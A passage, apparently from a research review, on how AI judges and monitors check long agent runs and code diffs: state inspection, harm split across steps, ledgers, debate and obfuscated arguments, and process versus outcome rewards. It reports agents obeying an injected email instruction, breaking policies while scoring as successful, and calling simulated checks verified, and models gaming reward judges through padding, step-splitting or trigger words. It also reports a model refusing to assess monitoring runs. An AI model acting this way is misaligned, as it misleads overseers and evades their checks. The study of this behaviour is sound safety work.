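If large diffs dilute attention, reviewing them piece by piece should help. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *AACR-Bench*, for which they collected 1,505 expert-checked comments on 200 pull requests. In one condition, a model reviewed each block of adjacent changed lines separately, with the pull request's title and description but no other code. In another, it worked as an agent that could explore the whole project.

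| Model and method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, block by block | 42.9% | 8.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, agent | 10.1% | 39.9% |
| GPT-5.2, block by block | 47.1% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.2, agent | 3.0% | 9.9% |

With Sonnet, reviewing block by block found four times as many of the known issues as the agent did, but it produced about 37 comments per pull request, compared with about two from the agent. A developer would have to read 11 or 12 of the block-by-block comments to find one that matched a known issue. Models wrote most of the reference comments, which may favour methods that comment a lot. Some of the unmatched comments may also be correct.

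The agent's low recall is probably due more to its tendency to make few comments than to how much it read. With Sonnet, it found only 12 percent of the issues visible in a single block, where exploring the project should make no difference. The comparison therefore changes the size of the pieces, the available context and the tendency to comment all at once.

In *SWR-Bench* (2025), one AI reviewer found roughly the same number of known issues in a pull request however many there were. Its recall fell from 38 percent on pull requests with one known issue to 9 percent on those with five or more, but 38 percent of one and 9 percent of five are both about 0.4 issues. One would expect this if the reviewer stops after a few comments. The drop in recall is therefore not strong evidence for splitting the change, because asking such a reviewer for a longer list might help as much.

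In CRBugBench, letting GPT-5.6 Sol hand separate questions to helper agents raised its recall by 6 points on bugs that people had missed but lowered it by 4 points on bugs they had caught. However, giving helpers separate questions is different from dividing the diff. None of these studies properly tested that, which would mean giving the same reviewer the same large change, once whole and once in pieces, with the same total number of comments allowed.

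### Two versions that differ in one place

A judge can also compare two versions of any output. Suppose an earlier version of the arthritis report said "once a week" and the new one says "once a day". A text comparison picks out the one changed word in a long report, and the judge can hardly overlook it. But the judge still has to know which schedule is correct, and the comparison won't show an error that both versions contain.

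Comparing two versions works well when the second is trustworthy. Luo and colleagues created the reference comments for their study by having a model compare each agent's solution with the task's hidden reference solution. To check this method, they gave GPT-5.5 two versions of 100 pull requests by human programmers, one as first submitted and one as merged after review. They asked it to infer from the differences what a reviewer might have objected to. Its comments covered 81 percent of the 126 objections that human reviewers had raised.

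In one case from the Swift networking library Alamofire, the first version tried to load a component that isn't available on Linux or Windows, and the merged version excluded those two systems. A model that sees both versions can explain the problem without having to find it. That explains how it could reach 81 percent when reviewers in the same study, who saw only one version, found about a quarter of the reference issues. The two figures come from different sets of code, but the main difference is that only the first task shows the model the fix.

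This makes comparison a good way to produce test data but a poor substitute for review, since nobody has a corrected version of new work to compare it with. Comparison is also less useful when two people or agents write their solutions independently, because almost every line may differ and the judge then has to read everything.

### Comparing the system before and after

A judge can inspect the system an agent has changed instead of reading the 200 steps of its run. In the first running example, comparing lists of files from before and after the run would show that the live files were gone, whatever the agent reported.

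*OfficePrism* (2026) describes an error that only such an inspection reveals. A user wanted to turn off automatic email replies. The agent chose the right account and the right tool, the tool reported no error, and the agent confirmed the change. But the agent had stored text where the program needed a yes or no, and the program treats any text as a yes, so the replies stayed on.

*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) used two judges with the same model and the same list of possible harms. One read the trajectory, and the other used read-only tools to look for harm in the system as the agent had left it.

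| Environment | Harmful runs | Trajectory judge | State judge | At least one of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File system | 44 | 68% | 89% | 93% |
| Browser | 22 | 23% | 95% | 95% |
| Desktop tasks | 61 | 67% | 64% | 77% |

Together, the judges caught 94 percent of the harmful runs in the first two environments, compared with 53 percent for the trajectory judge alone. Nearly all of that came from the state judge. In those tasks, the researchers varied how the agent caused a given harm, for example by changing the folder that received stolen data. Some of these changes left a trajectory that looked harmless.

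The results are less favorable on the desktop tasks, the only ones with enough harmless runs for a useful false alarm rate. That rate was 7 percent for the trajectory judge and 16 percent for the state judge, so it must be between 16 and 23 percent when either judge can flag a run. Recall minus the false alarm rate is 0.60 for the trajectory judge alone and between 0.54 and 0.61 for the pair. Adding the state judge finds more harm on these tasks, but the extra false alarms cancel the gain by this measure.

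A single judge given both the trajectory and the tools missed more harm than the state judge did, and on the desktop tasks it used its tools only about half as often. It seems to have relied on the agent's account instead of checking the facts.

The state judge saw only the final state, so it couldn't compare the system before and after the run. In one run, an agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't tell them from documents that had never existed. A copy of the system from before the run would have solved this. For step 137, where the damage consists entirely of missing files, a judge without such a copy would be nearly useless.

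Even a complete comparison can't show whether the agent was allowed to make the changes. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) argues that evaluators should ask this about every step that changes something, because an agent can do what the user asked and also alter records that nobody told it to touch. A before-and-after list would include those records if it covered the whole system and not just the part the task was about, but somebody would still have to compare it with the user's instructions.

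An agent can also reach the correct end state without following the correct procedure. Mohammadi's support agent could skip the eligibility check and still pay the right refund, and inspecting the accounts would not reveal the skipped check. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) examined three models on simulated airline and retail customer service, where the standard score depends largely on the final database. Depending on the model and the setting, 27 to 78 percent of the runs counted as successful involved a violation, such as ignoring a policy or giving the customer false information.

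Such percentages depend heavily on what counts as a violation. In *Willful Disobedience* (2026), 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score on a similar test broke at least one rule. But the most common violation in the study was messaging the customer and calling a tool at the same time, which broke the instructions but probably harmed nobody. A judge that rejected all 48 runs would treat such lapses as seriously as a refund to the wrong person. Cao and colleagues used GPT-5 to find violations, so some of the violations they reported may be GPT-5's mistakes.

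The objection still holds for some harms. State comparison can't detect a false promise to a customer, a skipped check that didn't matter this time, or an agent reading private data without permission, because none of these has to change anything in the system. Only the record of the run can show them.

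## Failures that no single part shows

Even a judge with the full record of a run can miss a fault if it looks at one step at a time. Judging parts separately works best when the decisive part looks wrong on its own. Step 137 and line 814, the decisive parts in the two running examples, both look routine out of context.

### How much a judge has to see

Some faults are visible in a single step. If an agent posts a customer's password on a public web page, a judge needs only that step to reject the run.

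Other faults show only when a judge compares distant parts of the output. Suppose an agent reads at step 3 that it must not contact customers directly, and at step 90 it emails a customer a polite and accurate answer. A judge that sees only one of these steps has no evidence of the violation.

Other faults appear only when the parts are added together, such as the 41 transfers of 250 euros that together exceed a daily limit of 10,000 euros. Even a judge that knows the limit has to add up the transfers to find the fault.

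Whether a part looks wrong also depends on what the judge knows. A pharmacist sees at once that daily methotrexate is wrong, while most people would have to look it up. If a developer copies the rule from step 3 into every prompt, a judge can tell from step 90 alone that the email is wrong. But this works only for facts that the developer knows will matter, and nobody would have known in advance that the directory listing at step 120 would. In CRBugBench, a reader could recognize fewer than half of the bugs from the diff alone, so faults that can be recognized from one part may be a minority in code.

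### Harm divided among harmless-looking steps

*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* tested judges on 50 agent tasks in which a harmful goal arrives as a series of requests that each look harmless. The judges recognized malicious intent with up to 86 percent accuracy, but they did significantly better when the goal was stated outright. Accuracy dropped sharply when the series also contained unrelated harmless requests. Basic prompt changes and groups of judges did not reliably help, and more capable models did not necessarily do better.

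Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, measured how much seeing the whole conversation helps. They gave one model, Gemma 4 26B, different views of the same runs and allowed a false alarm rate of up to 10 percent. They counted a flag as well timed if it fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the action that completed the harm.

| What the judge reads and assesses | Harmful runs flagged | First flag well timed |
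|---|---|---|
| One message from the agent | 78% | 33% |
| Everything so far, all tasks together | 96% | 17% |
| Everything so far, the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| Quotes extracted from everything so far | 93% | 50% |

When judges saw the whole conversation, the share of harmful runs they missed fell from 22 percent to between 4 and 7 percent. But with the 10 percent false alarm rate, only about 9 percent of the flags from the judge with the highest recall would be correct if one run in 100 were harmful.

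A judge reading single messages caught 78 percent of the runs, which is surprising because the harm is supposed to be invisible in any one request. This is probably because, when Pramod and colleagues made the runs, the model that wrote the agent's replies could see the overall goal and sometimes acted on it early. In 636 of 1,059 runs, a language model that labelled them found a plainly harmful action before the agent committed to the final goal. Recall would probably be lower on runs without such an action.

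Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps. An early flag may prevent harm, but it can also stop a run that was never going to cause any. Pramod and colleagues made versions in which the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. With most models, judges that assessed the agent's actions still flagged 28 to 48 percent of these versions.

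The benchmark also covers agents that follow a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Such an action can look normal unless the judge also knows what the user asked for. The judge that read one message caught 82 percent of these runs, and the one that assessed the latest action in light of everything so far caught 99.7 percent. But the judge that read everything and assessed all tasks together did hardly better than guessing. The harmless runs contained the same malicious instruction, and the only difference was that the agent refused it. A judge that reads the whole run can still fail if its prompt tells it to assess the wrong thing.

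Some test sets can't show whether a judge with high recall also flags safe runs. *RePolicy* (2026) describes AgentHazard, a collection of 2,653 runs whose steps may look valid one at a time but cause harm together. It contains no safe runs, so a judge that flagged everything would get a perfect score.

### Evidence the run already contained

If part of an output is wrong only because it conflicts with something else, a judge can find the error from the record only if the record contains both. Wang and colleagues, whose study includes the agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner", checked for this in their 95 failed runs. In 68 (72 percent), something in the run contradicted the error before the failure.

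Agents rarely used this evidence. In 41 of the 68 runs, an agent had it in its input and never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged it but did not act on it. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven runs, and those runs still failed.

In 32 of the 68 runs, the evidence was already in the record when the error occurred, so a judge comparing each new step with the earlier record could have objected immediately. In the other 36, the evidence appeared later, and the judge would have had to go back to the step with the error. Summaries make this harder if they omit that step's details. For the remaining 27 of the 95 failures, the judge would have needed outside knowledge or a check of the environment.

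These figures probably make the judge's task look easier than it is. The annotator, a language model, knew that each run had failed, and contradictions are easier to spot in hindsight. The sample also leaves out successful runs. Agents that noticed a contradiction and corrected the error would often have succeeded, so the share of ignored evidence is likely to be lower across all runs. Successful runs may also contain observations that seem to contradict a correct belief, which would cause false alarms from a judge looking for contradictions. The annotator estimated that an independent judge reading the unused evidence could have caught 74 percent of the failures, but the researchers didn't run such a judge.

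### Judging a ledger

A ledger collects facts from distant parts of a run before a judge scores them. In *Paranoid Monitors*, one model reads the full run and writes the ledger, which lists the relevant facts in neutral language, such as who asked for a payment, who received it and how much it was. A second model gets only this list, compares it with specific safety rules and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

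The test used four kinds of fault. An agent paid an address that differed by one letter from the right one, paid Olivia when a file showed that the user meant Jake, spent money on dining when the user had allowed payments only for the resort, or split one prohibited payment into several smaller ones. A judge can detect the first three only by comparing the payment with earlier information, and the fourth only by adding the payments together.

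Among the longest runs, the standard monitor could barely distinguish malicious ones from harmless ones. With the ledger, it could again distinguish them clearly for most of these faults. The ledger helped all seven Claude models in the test on the spending rule, but the weakest model gained little on the more complex faults.

A ledger can keep the facts of a fault but lose their significance, as happened with the smaller payments. Its neutral wording sometimes failed to make clear that the payments formed a dangerous pattern, so the second model gave them lower scores. The standard monitor was still often worse on this fault. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 80 to 100 percent of these runs, apparently because it misread the task as a request to help launder money.

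The comparison also favours the ledger. The researchers gave the first model a separate extraction prompt for each fault, specifying what kind of fact to look for. They gave the standard monitor one general prompt, under which actions without explicit authorization "are not suspicious". Spending dining money without permission is one such action. Giving the standard monitor the same rules as the second model would show how much of the improvement comes from the ledger itself.

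Pramod and colleagues tested extraction without prompting for particular faults. One model copied out at least five suspicious quotes, and a second model judged them, seeing nothing else but the user's first message. This method caught 93 percent of the harmful runs, about the same as a judge that read everything. The runs averaged only 30 to 42 messages, so there was little text for extraction to remove.

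### Summaries of summaries

Suppose a model summarizes each group of 20 steps in a 200-step run and then summarizes the ten summaries, and a judge reads only the result. To detect the forbidden email, the judge needs both the rule from step 3 and the email from step 90. If each has a 90 percent chance of surviving each round, independently, both reach the judge in

$$0.9^4 \approx 66\%$$

of cases. Every summary can be accurate and still leave out what matters. "The agent read the project guidelines" and "the agent answered open questions" are both true.

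For the 41 transfers, a summary that gives the total, such as "41 transfers, 10,250 euros in total", makes the breach easier to see than the full record does. A summary such as "paid several suppliers" leaves out the information needed to see it. An ordinary program that adds up the amounts would be more reliable than either a summary or the full record, provided somebody knew in advance which total to watch.

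A running memory has a similar weakness. MAGE, a system for monitoring agents, keeps a short text memory and updates it as the run proceeds, so it has to decide what to keep before it knows what will matter. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, compared it with a method that compresses the run only after it is complete:

1. A language model reads the whole run, followed by 16 special tokens. Its activations at those tokens become the compressed version, which consists of numbers instead of text.
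2. A second copy of the model reads the whole run again, with the compressed version added at the end.
3. A small classifier turns the second copy's final activations into a probability that the run is unsafe.

The first model learns what to keep by training on runs labelled safe or unsafe. The second model also has the full run, so it can in principle recover a detail missing from the compressed version.

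With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, TRACE reached 91.6 percent accuracy on the agent-safety benchmark ASSEBench, compared with 83.1 percent for MAGE and 80.2 percent for ordinary fine-tuning. On two other benchmarks, it beat MAGE by only about one point. Runs in one of these average two or three turns, so that benchmark barely tests how well TRACE judges long outputs.

A smaller test comes closer to the three kinds of fault. Hong and colleagues sorted cases from LongSafety, a benchmark of long contexts, by where the evidence lies. "Few signs" means up to three decisive passages in a longer harmless text. "Early cue" means that the judge has to link a cue to a consequence at least four turns later, and "combination" means that no passage is unsafe alone. The table shows recall:

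| Method | Few signs | Early cue | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| MAGE | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| TRACE | 61% | 63% | 61% |

The paper doesn't give false alarm rates here, but its accuracy, F1 and recall imply rates of about 22 percent for TRACE and 28 to 34 percent for MAGE. On cases that are unsafe only in combination, MAGE therefore seems to have flagged safe texts about as often as unsafe ones, while TRACE flagged unsafe texts more often by about 37 percentage points. These estimates are rough, because the published scores imply that 45 percent of the combination cases were unsafe for TRACE and 49 percent for MAGE, although both judged the same texts.

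In another test, Hong and colleagues lengthened texts to more than 8,000 words. MAGE's safety rate, the benchmark's main score, fell from 78 to 55 percent, while TRACE's fell only from 79 to 76. But the test put the most relevant passages first, so MAGE had to retain them through thousands of less relevant words. A running memory would have an easier time with a run where the trouble comes at the end.

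It is also unclear whether TRACE's second model rereads the run for evidence. When Hong and colleagues replaced the compressed version with one from another run that had the same safe or unsafe label, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 92 to 82 percent. But accuracy would also stay high after such a swap if the compressed version mostly carried a verdict, and then the second reading would do little to recover lost details. Swapping in a compressed version from a run with the opposite label would help settle this.

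TRACE can also miss a fault when no information has been lost. In one run, a user asked an agent to read an email. The email contained an instruction to send the user's future flights to another address, and the agent obeyed. TRACE had access to the request, the email and the action but still judged the run safe.

### Flagging first and rereading later

A step-level judge can flag suspicious steps for a second judge to reread in context, which combines local and global judgement with less computation. Suppose the first judge flags 95 percent of decisive steps and 5 percent of sound ones, or about ten steps in a sound 200-step run. If the second judge confirms 90 percent of the real faults and 1 percent of the false alarms, the pair catches about 86 percent of faulty runs and wrongly flags about 10 percent of sound ones. Without the second judge, almost every sound run would have at least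 one false alarm.

The second judge never sees a fault that the first one missed, though. DeFA's final comparison has the same limit, and with GLM-5.2 the labelled step was missing from its list of suspect steps in 17 percent of runs. The method fails completely on the 41 transfers, since the first judge has no reason to flag any of them. Checking the whole run regardless of the flags would cover such cases but would raise more false alarms.

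### Letting two models argue

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to supervise AI systems stronger than humans. Two models argue about whether an output is sound, and a judge decides who is right. The judge doesn't have to search the whole output, because each model has an incentive to find the weak point in the other's case.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from code review. One model writes a large code change, and a second claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first model defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the production system uses a different version of the library, so the judge now only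 has to check a version number.

Debate could work for all three kinds of fault, provided the critic can find them. The critic could show the judge the rule from step 3 next to the email from step 90, or point out that 41 times 250 is 10,250. The judge can check either one quickly.

The original paper on debate reported only a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits. *No One Monitor Fits All* has since tested debate on agent runs, comparing five monitoring methods using five models. The best method on average was a debate in which the judge saw only the arguments, not the run. It raised GPT-4o's AUC by 0.31, but GPT-5 did well enough by reading the run directly, and weaker models gained less. Debate may therefore add little on tasks where a strong judge can already find the fault itself.

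### When neither side can find the flaw

The main objection to debate is that a dishonest model can spread a flaw through an argument so that nobody can point to it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) defines an obfuscated argument as one that both debaters know is flawed, but where finding the flaw would take more computation than either has available. The critic may be right that the conclusion is false and still lose because it can't identify the wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that such arguments also arose in earlier experiments.

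One reply is to make the author write out the complete argument in a form that people can check. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proved that an honest debater can then win with a feasible amount of computation. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that that written argument can be far too long for an AI to produce, even when the version an AI can check is short. The debate can then follow only a limited path through the argument, which makes obfuscation possible again.

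The 2025 protocol changes the critic's task. The author breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the critic assigns each a probability of being true. The author then picks a probability it considers wrong, and the debate continues there. If the argument hides a flaw that neither side can find, the critic can give many of the claims low probabilities, and the author can't reliably show that any of those probabilities is unreasonable.

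The drawback is that the judge will also reject some correct arguments. An honest author is guaranteed to be able to win only if the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims don't overturn the conclusion. An early version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem, which the July 2026 revision corrects.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, show why stability matters so much. Suppose an author claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support a conclusion, which counts as true if more than half do. If the conclusion is false, at least a sixth of all the papers don't support it although the author says they do. A critic who checks a random paper from the supposed two thirds therefore has at least a

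$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}$$

chance of finding a false claim. Eleven such checks will find one about 96 percent of the time. But if the author claims that 50 of 99 papers support the conclusion, a single false claim is enough to reverse the result, and the critic may have to check all 50.

Their protocol lets the critic object that an argument depends too much on single parts, in which case the author loses. The number $\rho$ measures this dependence and is 4 for the two-thirds example. If a claim needs all of its $n$ parts to be true, $\rho = n$. When the argument has $d$ levels of smaller and smaller claims, one run of the debate catches a false conclusion with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$. With six levels, catching one could take on the order of $4^6 = 4{,}096$ runs if $\rho = 4$, or a million if every claim needs all ten of its parts to be true.

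Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can learn whether a part is right only by asking for a judgement on it. This is a problem for outputs with a decisive fragment, since one wrong part is enough to change the verdict. A model could still check all 1,200 lines of the invoice diff, but the work multiplies if each check rests on a further chain of claims. The proof doesn't rule out faster methods for critics that can use other information about where the flaw is.

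These results show that an honest debater can win under certain conditions, not that training will produce one. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervising advanced AI should centre on learning.

For code, authors can make an argument more stable by adding evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest writing enough tests that the case for a change doesn't depend on any single one. In the invoice example, one test could log in as a customer and request somebody else's invoice, and others could try the same through the mobile app and with an expired account. If line 814 were wrong, several of these tests would probably fail, and a critic could show that the change is unsafe without finding the line.

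## Training on a verdict about the whole or about its parts

Developers also use judges' verdicts to train models, so a missed fragment affects what the model writes later. How much harm a miss does depends on how the training method turns a score into changes in the model.

### One score for every token

In reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a judge or a test scores them, and training makes the choices in high-scoring outputs more likely. A widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several outputs for the same task and compares their rewards. Output $i$, with reward $r_i$, gets the advantage

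$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

Write $a_{i,t}$ for the token at position $t$ of that output, $s_{i,t}$ for the text before it and $\pi_\theta$ for the model with parameters $\theta$. Each token contributes

$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

to the update, which makes the token more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. The advantage does not depend on $t$. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, prove that with a single reward at the end, filler and the critical step get exactly the same credit.

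Suppose a coding model writes four versions of the invoice diff, a judge scores them 9, 7, 6 and 6 out of 10, and the highest-scoring version contains the faulty line 814. That version's advantage is about 1.6, so training reinforces line 814 along with the 1,199 good lines. *TACO* (2026) points out the reverse problem, that training penalizes sound reasoning whenever a later tool call spoils the answer.

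However, training averages over many such groups. If the judge never notices the missing ownership check, diffs with and without the check will score the same on average, and the pushes on line 814 will cancel out. The reward then neither teaches the model the flaw nor corrects it. The danger is greater if the flaw comes with something the judge likes. Leaving out the check makes a diff slightly shorter and simpler, so a judge that prefers simple code and overlooks the gap would train the model to leave the check out.

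GRPO can also localize credit without step scores. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so if all the outputs start with the same tokens, their effects on those tokens cancel and only the later parts get credit. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that this makes GRPO equivalent, under mild assumptions, to a method with step rewards, and reports that outputs often share beginnings. This would help if eight runs were identical up to step 136 and only some of them then deleted the live files. But independently sampled 200-step runs will rarely stay identical for that long.

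### What a weak judge teaches

If each flag lowers an output's reward by one point, the average reward gap between flawed outputs and their sound originals equals the judge's paired discrimination $\Delta$. In Mohammadi's support-desk test, $\Delta$ was 0.16 for the judge that saw only the reply and 0.83 for the one that checked each step.

If the model writes the flawed version with probability $p$, and training uses the rewards without rescaling them, the average push on the log-odds of the flaw is proportional to

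$$-\,p(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

The weaker judge therefore pushes the model away from the flaw about five times as slowly. The random part of each update doesn't shrink with it. With the same noise, training needs

$$\left(\frac{0.83}{0.16}\right)^2 \approx 27$$

times as many outputs before the push stands out equally clearly. Rare flaws are slow to disappear with either judge. At $p = 0.01$, about 92 percent of groups of eight contain no flawed output to compare with the others.

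*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a similar result for GRPO, in which the push is proportional to recall minus the false alarm rate ($R - F$), divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. Their model predicts that a weak judge only delays learning as long as $R - F$ is positive, but real training budgets are limited. *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), lists the scores from one of Rad and colleagues' coding experiments. A model trained on correct rewards scored 20.8. With $R - F = 0.3$, the score was 16.0 when the judge's errors mostly rejected correct programs and 14.6 when they mostly accepted wrong ones. Accepting wrong programs therefore seems to do more damage than rejecting correct ones.

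The prediction that errors only delay learning also assumes that the judge errs at random. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with built-in errors. Random errors mostly slowed learning. But when the checker also accepted any output containing the word "python", the model learned to write imitation code with arbitrary answers. Gupta and Joshi report that the model's final accuracy was 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a correct checker. The checker's error rate at the start of training did not predict such a collapse.

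Dilution could be one of these exploitable errors, because the model controls the length of its output. Suppose a judge deducts one point from each output it flags, and it flags 80 percent of flawed outputs with 20 steps, 30 percent of flawed outputs with 200 steps, and 5 percent of sound outputs. Adding 180 harmless steps to a flawed 20-step output would reduce its average penalty by 0.5 points. Removing the flaw would reduce it by 0.75 points, but padding may be easier to learn. An experiment could test whether models learn to pad by training them against judges with different degrees of dilution and letting them choose their output length.

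### Rewards for results, steps and spans

An outcome reward gives one score to the final result or the whole output. The score can come from a test, a comparison with a known answer, or a judge that assesses the output as a whole. A process reward scores each step, and a span-level reward applies to particular words.

Developers sometimes combine step scores into a single reward. Suppose a judge estimates the probability that each step is correct, giving 0.99 to every sound step and 0.10 to step 137:

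| Rule | Sound run, 200 steps | Same run with the bad step | Sound run, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.990 | 0.986 | 0.990 |
| Product | 0.134 | 0.014 | 0.818 |
| Minimum | 0.990 | 0.100 | 0.990 |
| Last step | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.990 |

The deletion barely changes the mean. It does lower the product, but the product also favours short runs, since every sound step lowers it slightly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the logarithm of each probability as the step's reward, and adding those logarithms is equivalent to taking the product. The last score is useful only if it covers all the steps so far, which requires the judge to still take step 137 into account at the end. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) describes a method called PURE, which uses the minimum because adding up step scores encourages gaming.

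If training then gives the combined score to every token, it again loses the location of the error. Attaching each reward to its own step preserves more of that information, but many methods credit a step with all the rewards from that step onward, since an action can only affect what follows. A penalty at step 137 then also falls on steps 1 to 136, unless the method subtracts an estimate of the reward still to come. *Know When to Stop* (2026) describes VPPO, a method that instead rewards the steps before the first error in a failed run and penalizes everything after it, which here would include 63 sound steps.

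### Right answers with wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on school mathematics. Outcome-based training used only the final answers. Process-based training used human-written solutions or human labels on the steps of 1,560 model solutions. The researchers measured how often the final answer was wrong and how often a correct answer was reached through at least one wrong step, a "trace error" that checking the final answer can't detect.

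The final answers were about equally good. Without reward models, 23.5 percent were wrong after outcome-based training and 22.3 percent after training to imitate human solutions. The trace error rates differed more, at 12.4 percent for the best purely outcome-based model and 3.8 percent for the best process-based one.

The reward explains only part of that gap. The model with 3.8 percent had first been trained to imitate human solutions, while the one with 12.4 percent had been given only five examples. When Uesato and colleagues combined imitation with training on final answers and used a reward model to choose among 96 attempts, trace errors fell to 3.7 percent. The figures are also uncertain. The 12.4 percent could be as low as 2.1 percent if both annotators had to find an error, or as high as 22.8 percent if only one did.

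Another result suggests that a model may learn to judge the parts of an output without many labels for those parts. The researchers used final-answer labels to train a reward model to predict, after each step, whether the final answer would be right. Its predictions agreed more closely with human labels of the steps than with the final-answer labels.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* credits Lightman and colleagues (2023) with showing that step-by-step feedback can be highly effective in mathematics. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (2023) argued for feedback on the parts of long texts, because people find it hard to compare two long outputs that each contain several kinds of flaw, and a single score doesn't identify which part the model should change. Finer feedback is not always better. In a comparison on summaries in *Text2Grad* (2025), a separate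 reward for every token did substantially worse than rewards for marked spans and used six to eight times as many annotation tokens.

ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests whether judges can find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained judges by rewarding only their final verdicts, and they also became better at finding that step. On the agent runs that Fan and colleagues had labelled, the gain was smaller, at 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points. The paper's explanation is that judging a mathematical answer usually requires checking every step, while an agent can fail by leaving something out.

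### The case for rewarding only results

The strongest practical argument against process rewards is that developers have done very well without them. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its reasoning model R1 says the company abandoned them because steps in general reasoning are hard to define and hard to label correctly, and because models learn to game the scores. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that checkable answers in mathematics and code seem to have provided enough signal on their own. Gupta and Joshi report that most open reasoning models now rely on training with such answers.

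Later work supports all three reasons. In *ScalePRM* (2025), models exploited the definition of a step. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, they split simple operations into many small steps. A solution with four correct steps and one wrong one scores 0.8, but splitting each correct step into five raises the score to 20/21, or about 0.95, without fixing the wrong step. Under another reward, models put the whole solution into a single step and scored 1 out of 1.

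Labeling steps accurately also remains difficult. Gupta and Joshi cite an error rate of about 20 percent in PRM800K, a large collection of step labels for mathematics. Fan and colleagues found that judges of agent runs have trouble telling harmless exploration from mistakes. In *AdaStep*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem, which is that some methods infer a step's value from how the run ends, but the ending also depends on later actions and on chance. Their method gives less weight to a step's estimated credit when later events explain most of the variation in the outcome.

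In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), a model trained on step scores for mathematics gamed them, raising its reward from about 0.1 to over 0.8 while its accuracy stayed near zero. In a separate analysis, 43 percent of the reward gained in training disappeared when the researchers rephrased the solutions without changing the mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model rewarded for matching human critiques also gamed its score. It began repeating the same criticism, and its final verdicts got worse.

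Process rewards also slow training. *PRPO* (2026) reports that adding a model to score the steps lengthened each training update from 46.8 to 84.0 seconds.

Outcome rewards can work even when the tests are poor. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a small coding model on 250 short programming tasks, once with about three tests per task and once with about 100. Nearly half of the programs that passed the weak tests but failed the thorough ones had real bugs. Yet after 400 training steps, the model trained on the weak tests was only 0.2 percentage points worse on new tasks. It made the same kinds of mistakes as before training, and no more often. A larger model, or one trained for longer, might learn to target the gaps in the tests.

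But R1's success doesn't show that judging the whole is better than judging the parts, because comparing a fixed check of the result with a learned judge of the steps changes both what is scored and how. Models can game a learned judge of whole outputs too. Gupta and Joshi describe a model trained on such a judge's verdicts that ended up producing only "Thought Process:" in 94 percent of its outputs. A fair comparison would use learned judges in both cases and change only whether they score the whole output or its steps.

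### When the final result looks fine

Checking only the final answer works well in mathematics because a wrong step usually makes the answer wrong. In the first running example, however, the tests pass even though step 137 deleted the live files, so an outcome reward based on those tests would reinforce the deletion.

This kind of failure already occurs in agents that search for information and answer questions. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning made the agents' answers more accurate but their search queries less safe. The answer check did not cover the queries. Adding a penalty for harmful queries restored safety with little loss of accuracy.

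A developer could use a broader final check, such as one that compares the files before and after the run. That check would detect the deletion, but GRPO would spread the penalty over all 200 steps. The remaining question is how much it helps to penalize only the step that caused the damage.

### Credit for the turn that made progress

Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ProCredit* by rewarding progress instead of penalizing damage. Their agents worked in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications where programs check whether a task is complete. After each turn (one action by the agent and its result), the researchers reran the checks and rewarded the turn for any increase in the share that passed.

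In one example task, an agent must move a wake-up alarm and switch off two others. An ordinary outcome reward gives zero to an agent that only reads the list of alarms and also to one that completes two of the three changes, because both fail the task. ProCredit gives about 0.17 points for each completed change, at the turn where it happens.

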